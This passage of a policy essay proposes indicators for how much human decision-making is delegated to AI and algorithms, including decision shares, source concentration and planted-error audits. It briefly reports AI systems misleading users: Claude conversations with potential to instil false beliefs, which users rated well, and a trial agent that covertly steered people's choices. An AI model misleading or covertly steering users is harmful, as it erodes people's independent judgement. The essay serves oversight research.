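AI companies' research is a useful test of such measures, because the companies keep detailed records and are automating quickly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this automation. One is a survey that staff would fill in whenever they made a high-stakes decision, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Staff would tick whether AI had suggested the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted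 without much change. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people had supervised it.

This is more informative than a yes or no, and a company could build it into the forms that managers already sign. But Chan and colleagues warn that staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and that companies would first have to agree on which decisions are high-stakes. Another of their metrics is a list of the actions that AI systems may take with and without human approval. Like a register, this list shows what AI is allowed to do but not how often it does it.

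Anthropic already publishes the share of its AI research and development that its AI model Claude "leads". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share is 26 percent, up from under 1 percent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that an overall share like this can hide lines of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has 100 lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 260 of the 1,000 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, so that people still handle most of the work in each. Or it might lead all ten tasks in 26 lines and none in the others, so that people at most supervise those 26 lines. The share is 26 percent in both cases.

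### 1.5 million conversations

Another project, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), measured people's influence over their own beliefs and actions. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, or write a message to a partner that the user sends word for word.

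A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers measured potential because it is rarely possible to tell someone's values from a transcript. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

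Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three severe categories, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent a user seemed to have taken an action that didn't reflect their values, often one they said they regretted. These two figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

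Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for false beliefs. They didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so the same rate could correspond to very different numbers of people.

Suppose every user has 200 conversations a year. If the severe ones are spread among users purely by chance, the share of users who have at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00076)²⁰⁰, or about 14 percent. If they all come from users whose every conversation is severe, the share is 0.076 percent. A company would need different remedies for a problem that many users have occasionally than for one that a very small group has constantly.

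The count also depends on how people divide their chats. Some of the troubling conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges, and each counted once. If the user had opened a new chat every day, the same exchanges could have counted as dozens of conversations.

The overall rate also depends on what people talk about. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. If a chatbot had 10 conversations about relationships for every 90 about coding, with rates of 8 and 0.5 percent, its overall rate would be 1.25 percent. Doubling the number of coding conversations would lower the overall rate to 0.9 percent, even though the rate for relationship conversations would still be 8 percent. As with the pooled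 share of decisions, reporting a separate rate for each subject avoids this problem.

To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't explain the whole increase. But the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

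Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of influence, because people can like a conversation that leaves them less able to judge for themselves.

The study covers personal choices, such as a woman leaving her husband because a chatbot told her to. A count of institutions' decisions cannot include these choices, because no bank or agency made them. An indicator built from institutions' records should leave them to separate studies like this one.

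### How systems, decisions and people compare

A good unit should give the same figure when an institution merely reorganises its software, but it should show when judgement becomes concentrated in fewer sources. It needs a total to divide by and data that someone can collect at a reasonable cost. It should also be hard for an institution to improve its figure without changing what it does.

Suppose the invented country's 50 benefit agencies switch to one shared model, but this time use it only for the same 50,000 decisions as before. The first row of the table shows the effect.

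| Test | Systems | Settled decisions in each field | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 models become one | Falls from 52 to 3 | No change | No change |
| An agency splits one assessment into three steps | May rise | No change | No change |
| Shows how concentrated judgement is | Not reliably | No | No |
| Total to divide by | None | All cases in the field | All applicants, or all adults |
| Cost of the data | Low | Moderate | High |
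| An easy way to lower the figure | List several systems as one | Add trivial cases that people decide | Report a shorter period |

The merger shows why one unit can't meet every demand. The share of benefit decisions that involve a model should stay at 10 percent, because claimants are just as likely as before to have a model assess them. But a fault that used to affect one agency's claimants can now affect all 50,000, and a figure that ignores the merger hides this concentration. The number of models does change, but it falls, which suggests that the country is using less AI.

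Decisions do best on the other tests if statisticians count settled cases rather than scores or alerts. Lenders and agencies already know how many applications they receive, so the total is available even where no algorithm is involved. The cost is moderate because case-management software can record whether a score was present, although older systems would need changes.

A count of people is better for arranging refunds, but it makes a poor main figure because it stops rising once it includes nearly everyone.

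All three figures can be manipulated. If the benefit agencies started counting 500,000 changes of address as decisions, and clerks handled them all, the algorithmic share would fall from 10 to 5 percent. A fixed list of consequential decisions for each field would prevent this. The definition of involvement should also be broad. Federal agencies have often used the "principal basis" test to take systems off the high-impact list, but it is hard to deny that a score was on an official's screen.

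### Three figures for each field

The best main figure is therefore the share of consequential decisions that involve an algorithm, reported separately for each field. It needs two other figures beside it. The effective number of sources, which weights each source by its share of decisions, shows whether many institutions depend on the same model. The distribution across people shows whether algorithmic decisions are spread widely or fall repeatedly on the same individuals.

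If each of the 50 benefits agencies decides 10,000 claims, of which its model handles 1,000 and its staff handle 9,000, each agency's staff have 1.8 percent of all the decisions and each model has 0.2 percent. Each agency's staff count as one source of judgement and each model as another. The squares of their shares add up to 0.0164, so the effective number is 1 / 0.0164, or about 61. If the agencies all share one model, that model has 10 percent of the decisions. The sum of the squares rises to 0.0262 and the effective number falls to about 38.

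| Figure | Lending | Benefits, 50 models | Benefits, one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential decisions | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Share involving a model | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Effective number of sources | 2.8 | 61 | 38 |
| Adults with at least one decision involving a model | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of such decisions per person reached | 3 | 1 | 1 |

An average of three loan decisions per person could hide the fact that some people applied nine times. If the model underrates these people, it does so on every application, and a table of averages wouldn't show the repetition.

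The merger lowers the effective number by more than a third but leaves the other figures for benefits unchanged. If the agencies then used the shared model for half of all claims, the share would rise to 50 percent and the effective number would fall to about 4.

If the agencies used no models, the effective number would be 50. With 50 separate models it rises to 61, because each agency then has two sources of judgement, its staff and its software. This is reasonable if staff and software judge differently. If an agency trained its model to copy its own staff, 61 is too high, because their errors overlap and they amount to less than two separate judgements.

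Card payments have no column because most are too minor to count as consequential, but a footnote should give their number, 500 million.

### The case for a single figure

Three figures for every field are hard to fit into a headline or a law. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) argues for one number. The paper observes that many sets of rules for AI call for human oversight, but none gives auditors a quantity they can calculate to check whether that oversight exists. It also points out that the combined effect on society can be harmful even when every firm follows the rules. A national figure could reveal an effect that inspections of individual firms would miss.

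Both points are fair, but a single number would mix up changes that need different responses. Suppose a government divides the algorithmic share by the effective number, so that the index rises when algorithms spread or when judgement becomes more concentrated. For benefits, the index starts at 10 / 61, or 0.16, and the merger raises it to 10 / 38, or 0.26. It would also rise to 0.26 if the agencies kept their separate models and used them for 16 percent of claims instead of 10. A regulator might respond to the merger by asking for a second supplier, but that would be pointless if the agencies had just begun to use their own models more.

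Combining fields also means deciding how much a loan decision matters compared with a benefits decision. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), on the economic gains from AI, recommends a set of series that show the differences between sectors, with their uncertainty, "rather than one falsely precise national score". That advice also makes sense for an indicator of human influence.

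If a government insists on one number, it could report how many fields have an algorithm involved in more than half of their consequential decisions. In the invented country, that is one field out of two. A large number of card payments can't dominate this figure, and anyone can check it. The figure still depends on how the government divides decisions into fields, so the list of fields should stay fixed for several years.

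No version of the indicator can show by itself when a value is too high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this problem for measures of automation in AI research, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding critical thresholds as an open research question. At first, the figures would be most useful for choosing where to inspect. For example, a field where the share doubles in a year deserves a closer look even if nobody knows what share would be safe.

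### Starting from registers of systems

Systems are easier to count than decisions or affected people because many governments already list them. An official who needs a figure this year could reasonably count the entries in a register, even though the figure would be flawed, because a count of consequential decisions might take years to set up.

A government can start from a register without using the number of entries as its indicator. The American inventory has 445 high-impact entries. For each one, the government could ask the agency how many cases of the kind it covers were settled last year, how many of them involved the system, and how many different people they concerned. The answers would give a count and the total to divide it by. Some agencies might only be able to estimate. Several entries might also cover parts of the same decision, so someone would have to check for overlap.

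This would take much less work than building a new reporting system, but it would miss any use that agencies failed to list, and it would still not cover private lenders, employers or landlords. To cover them, a regulator would have to ask the companies that sell the software.

### A rule applied a million times

The strongest objection to the whole approach is that an algorithm can strengthen people's influence. Suppose a parliament sets an income limit for housing benefit, and 5,000 clerks apply it to a million claims. Some clerks ignore the limit for people they feel sorry for, and others demand papers that the law doesn't mention. The government then replaces the clerks with a simple program that applies the limit exactly as parliament wrote it. The algorithmic share rises from zero to 100 percent, even though parliament now has more influence over who gets the benefit.

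If voters elect a government that promises to raise the limit, an official changes one number in the program and all later decisions follow the new law. With 5,000 clerks, the change might take months and never reach some offices. Voters therefore have more influence over the outcome with the program, although people settle fewer cases.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine how people could lose power permanently, but they write that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including the forces that speed up the process but leaving out those that slow it, such as organised opposition. He borrows a historian's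 metaphor in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

The case of England's exam grades supports Jedlička, since students and parents organised and won. But an agency that chooses to adopt a system may not be able to reverse that choice later. If it dismisses the 5,000 clerks, there may be nobody five years later who remembers how to assess a claim by hand. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes loss of control at the scale of humanity as a build-up of many local decisions to delegate, each of which may be rational. Each agency could have a good reason to adopt a system and then find it harder to go back.

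The benefit program also moves influence from some people to others. Clerks lose their discretion, so a claimant with an unusual problem can no longer persuade one of them to make an exception. Whoever can edit the income limit now controls a million decisions. The program carries out the voters' wishes more faithfully if that person is accountable to parliament, but if a minister can change the limit in secret, it carries out the minister's wishes just as faithfully, and no clerk can refuse. The same program can therefore extend accountable people's control while concentrating it among fewer people.

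The problem is worse with a trained model than with a written rule. Anyone can see what happens when a rule's income limit rises from 20,000 to 25,000. But an official who wants a fraud model to be more lenient towards people with irregular incomes may have to ask the vendor to retrain it, and may not know in advance who else will get a different score.

The indicator should therefore record, for each large source of judgement, who can change it, whether they answer to the people affected, and how long the last change took. That time can vary widely, from the four days in England to the four years in Australia. A regulator could also ask whether an agency can work without the system for a week.

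Even if involvement isn't the same as lost influence, the algorithmic share is useful because in most fields it sets an upper limit on the share of decisions that people have handed to algorithms. If a model is involved in 10 percent of benefit decisions, officials can't have handed more than 10 percent of them to it. The main exception is software that acts before a case exists, for instance by discouraging people from applying.

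### Testing whether reviewers would notice

To learn how far the true figure is below the upper limit, an inspector needs to know whether people would overrule a wrong output. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring the share of actions in some fields that AI starts and the rate at which humans override them. The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If officials override 1 percent of a model's recommendations, the model may be excellent, or the officials may be approving recommendations without reading them.

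Planted errors can help distinguish between these explanations. Pistillo and colleagues propose giving human decision-makers deliberately flawed AI proposals and recording how many they reject. The US Transportation Security Administration does something similar when it projects images of weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. For loans, an inspector could add fake applications with obviously wrong scores to the underwriters' queue and remove them before the lender pays out any money.

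Suppose underwriters miss 10 percent of the planted errors and benefit officials miss 90 percent. Multiplying each rate by the share of that group's decisions that involve an algorithm gives the proportion of its decisions in which an algorithm is involved and the reviewer would miss an error.

| Field | Share involving a model | Planted errors that reviewers miss | Share where an error would get through |
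|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Benefits | 10% | 90% | 9% |

By this measure, people have given up more of their judgement in benefits than in lending, although lenders use a model six times as often. The calculation assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Its precision depends on the number of tests. With 100 planted errors in a field and a true miss rate of 30 percent, the estimate would usually be within about 9 percentage points of the true rate.

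Reviewers may take more care if they suspect they are being tested, so test results probably make human review look better than it is. Some results might still be worrying. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly meant to favour. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside how often people chose the same option without the agent's advice.

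Planted errors show whether an official can correct a mistake, but not whether a claimant can get an official to listen. For that, the inspector would need to know how many people challenge a decision and how often the outcome changes. Appeals alone give a biased picture, because people who expect to lose, or who don't know that software was involved, may never appeal.

### The records it would need

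Vendors would have to report which institutions use each model and version, how many cases it processed at each institution, and which settings the customer can change. Without this information, a regulator can't tell whether 300 lenders use one model or 300. Vendors may consider their customer lists confidential, but they could send them to the regulator privately, and the public would only need to see the effective number. A competition authority would be well placed to calculate it, because it already uses the same formula to measure market concentration.

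Institutions would have to count all consequential decisions, including those that people make without algorithms. For each case, they should log the computed steps and what the reviewer did with them. They should also give each affected person a code that stays the same across cases, so that they can report how many people were subject to one decision, two, or nine. The code wouldn't link a person's records across institutions unless they all used the same code for that person.

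A survey of the public could fill that gap and would also reach people who never applied because they expected a refusal. But people's accounts of how they use AI may be unreliable. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most of the studies it discusses examine intentions, willingness or self-reported use, not whether people actually relied on AI in consequential decisions. The survey should therefore ask about events people can remember, such as whether they applied for a loan, disputed the decision and got a different one. Asking whether they feel in control would be less informative, since Claude's users often liked the conversations most likely to mislead them.

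The statistical office could then ask each respondent for permission to look up their cases at the institutions they named. In the invented country, a random sample of 10,000 adults would include about 2,000 whose loan applications the vendor's model had scored and about 500 whose benefit claims had gone through an agency's model. That is enough to estimate the overlap between the two groups without matching the whole population's records. The people who trust institutions least might refuse, so the office should compare the survey answers of those who refused with the answers of those who agreed.
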